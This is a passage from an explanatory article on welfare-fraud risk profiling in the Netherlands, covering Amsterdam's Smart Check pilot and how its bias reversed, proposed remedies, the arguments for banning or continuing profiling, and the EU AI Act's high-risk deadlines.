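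In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also grew substantially. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that balancing the results for migrants overall could still leave a smaller group, such as migrant women, worse off.

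City officials were optimistic. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

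Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. The developers had trained the model on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so it probably overestimated the risk in ordinary applications. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. The published accounts don't give the number of wrong flags for women and men. But suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, so that women were wrongly flagged 22% more often. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. The city could not fully reproduce its results when it reran the tests for the journalists, which makes the cause harder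 to find.

Accounts of the pilot also conflict. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Unflagged applications reached enforcement only if another employee sent them there, according to the register, so the pilot could have undercounted the problems the model missed.

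The alderman responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting contract. The trial served its purpose by exposing the model's problems before the city adopted it permanently. But the city then returned to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

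### Remedies short of a ban

One remedy is to define the label more narrowly. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), an interim report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission set up after the childcare scandal, describes how the Dutch definition of fraud became broad. The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, recommended using the word only for deception with presumed intent. In 2013 the cabinet instead treated any culpable failure to provide information as fraud, including many mistakes.

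A model trained only on deliberate fraud would be less likely to score honest mistakes as fraud, but it would have few examples to learn from. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a random sample of 3,400 would include about 100 cases, and investigators would have to establish intent in each one. It may be more practical to keep the broad label, call it "error" and offer help to the people flagged.

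Training on random checks, as Rotterdam planned for its successor model, would have given Smart Check a realistic base rate and removed the bias in whom officials chose to investigate, but random checks can't correct a vague label. Carolus Grütters went further than Rotterdam's plan and proposed to the state commission that the law require random selection, unless an agency can show that this is impossible and that its own method doesn't discriminate.

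Removing proxies has worked poorly on its own. Smart Check had no inputs for nationality or gender, but its errors still differed by both. The state commission describes a more recent failure involving OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 inspectors reported software errors, outdated data and proxies that could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The service had received warnings in 2020 about possible discrimination but stopped using the tool only after the inspection.

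Human review offers more protection if the reviewer can dismiss a flag before it leads to an investigation. According to the city's register entry, one enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. Some wrongly flagged applicants may therefore have had only a second reading of their file. Amnesty International objects that the unequal treatment has already happened by the time a human intervenes, and that reviewers tend to defer to automated advice. Its first objection is strongest when selection leads directly to a home visit or a delayed payment. The city planned staff training and instructions to address the second, but it is unclear how well they worked.

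Notice and appeal could help people who know that something has gone wrong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has called for a law requiring decisions that directly affect people to explain how an algorithm contributed. The institute can hear complaints about discrimination in such government decisions only if they concern race and social security. Otherwise people must go to an administrative court, which many can't afford. The government is preparing a law to widen this protection and expects to publish a draft in the first half of 2027.

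But even a well-informed applicant can't see how a model treats thousands of other people. The state commission therefore wants agencies to test for discrimination in advance and to monitor the results. It also proposes a central supervisor, because several agencies may profile the same people. If five agencies each check 2% of the population at random and independently, a person has about a 10% chance of being checked at least once. If each agency instead uses a profile that selects 10% of a particular kind of household, the chance for those households rises to 41%. Each agency might consider its own profile proportionate without seeing the combined effect.

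### The case for stopping

In May 2026 the commission called for an end to the Dutch government's current and planned data-driven profiling. It recommends random checks, or checks on everyone, because these are easier to explain and less likely to discriminate. Before resuming profiling, the government would have to show that it is necessary and proportionate and has no discriminatory effects. The commission's final report in June repeated the call, according to *Commission*, an article in the Delft university publication Delta.

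The commission argues that agencies often claim without evidence that profiling is effective, especially compared with random checks. They also tend to judge success by the number of violations found, when the purpose of enforcement is to get people to follow the rules. Profiling could reduce compliance if people outside the targeted groups realise that they are unlikely to be checked.

Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, goes further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying research shows that random sampling is at least as effective. Results from deployed systems don't support this as a general claim about finding violations. By the agencies' own figures, Rotterdam's model found 1.5 times as many violations as random selection, and the DWP's found 2.9 times as many. Random checks could still be better overall once the harm to innocent people,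 the cost of the model and the effect on compliance are included.

Random selection would also be a poor replacement for the first screening of applications. Suppose 112 of 1,600 applications, or 7%, deserve investigation, and the city has time to investigate 112. If it chose those at random, only about eight of them would deserve investigation. Checking every applicant would find more but could be very intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant's home.

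Amnesty International's argument for a ban is broader. It wants states to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, whether the profile is learned or written by hand and whether or not a human makes the final decision. It argues that agencies often record mistakes as fraud and that their records also reflect existing inequality, so profiles based on them direct suspicion at people already disadvantaged. It concludes that profiling can't be justified under human rights law because technical fixes and human review don't remove this unequal treatment and the benefits are doubtful.

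The evidence from Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the childcare scandal supports much of this argument, particularly the criticism of labels and technical fixes. The assertion that fraud profiles can't make accurate predictions is too strong, though. In the American simulation that used random tax audits, 86% of the credit claims selected for having the largest predicted overclaims did contain one. Amnesty International also argues that agencies should presume a correlation is spurious unless they have ruled this out. That may be a sensible burden of proof before the state investigates someone, but a feature can help predict a violation without causing it.

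The legal objection doesn't depend on accuracy, so better data can't settle it. Amnesty International considers it unfair to treat a particular debtor as a suspect because of what other debtors have done, even if people in debt hide income more often. Someone might reasonably accept profiling for a brief document check but reject it for a home visit.

### The case for continuing

Defenders of profiling point out that agencies can't investigate everyone and that human selection is biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described ending the project as a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city has promised a report on that bias but postponed it several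 times.

This is a good argument for testing caseworkers as carefully as models, but it doesn't show that the two are interchangeable. Even a biased caseworker may refer an application because of a specific discrepancy, which the applicant can answer, whereas Smart Check scored only a few facts about the applicant's circumstances. It would be better to compare Smart Check with a process in which caseworkers must record a specific discrepancy for each referral and some applications are checked at random to find problems that don't appear in the file.

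The model's failure in one pilot also doesn't prove that every such model will fail. Its developers could have raised the threshold and used representative data, and the DWP is now testing its own model for selecting claims. But each new version would need another trial with real applicants, so people who have little choice about applying for welfare would bear some of the harm from its mistakes.

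### Hilde Weerts's intermediate position

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts explains that these methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether it is justified, which population to compare it with or how it affects the people concerned. Forcing a model to meet a numerical target can also fail to achieve the target's purpose. Amsterdam, for example, could have equalised its measure by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants, which would not have helped any migrants.

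Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty International that the government's record may justify stopping profiling, but thinks it should be possible in some cases "if you really do it right". That would require lawyers and experts on the benefit as well as data scientists, and Weerts doubts that it would always be worthwhile. It might be better to prevent fraud. Weerts's position seems the most defensible for checks with mild consequences, although the Amsterdam trial shows how hard it is to do profiling right.

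Nearly thirty organisations, including government bodies, universities and campaign groups, have drafted a technical agreement on how to do profiling properly. The draft, opened for consultation in March 2026, calls for evidence that profiling is suitable, discussions with the people affected, a test in practice and an independent audit. The agreement isn't binding, and its drafters could not agree on indirect racial discrimination. The majority accepts that such discrimination could in theory be justified. Amnesty International and two other groups hold that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling, so the agreement should not allow for one.

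### The government's response and the EU's deadlines

The Dutch government has neither accepted nor rejected the call to stop. In a July letter to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026), the interior minister promised to address profiling in a wider response to the commission's final report but gave no date. DUO is developing a new system to find students who misuse the grant for living away from home. The education minister has confirmed that the system will be independently audited before use.

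The government has made a clearer decision about the commission's "discrimination test", a self-assessment in which public bodies look for unfair treatment in their own procedures. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) reports that the minister refused to make the test compulsory, arguing that it was too new and that compulsion could weaken its effect. The ministry will instead spend more than €4.3 million by 2030 encouraging its use. In June, parliament rejected a motion to make the test compulsory, although it had earlier backed a similar demand.

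The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that determine access to public benefits as high-risk, though it doesn't ban welfare profiling in general. Providers of high-risk systems must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce bias in their data. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including public benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

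The effect of these duties will depend partly on whether agencies recognise their systems as high-risk. By 26 March 2026, Dutch public bodies had classified only 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the national register as high-risk, and the data protection authority suspects that they are overlooking others. The Act also allows agencies to register high-risk policing and migration systems in a non-public section with fewer details, so outsiders may not know that a system exists.
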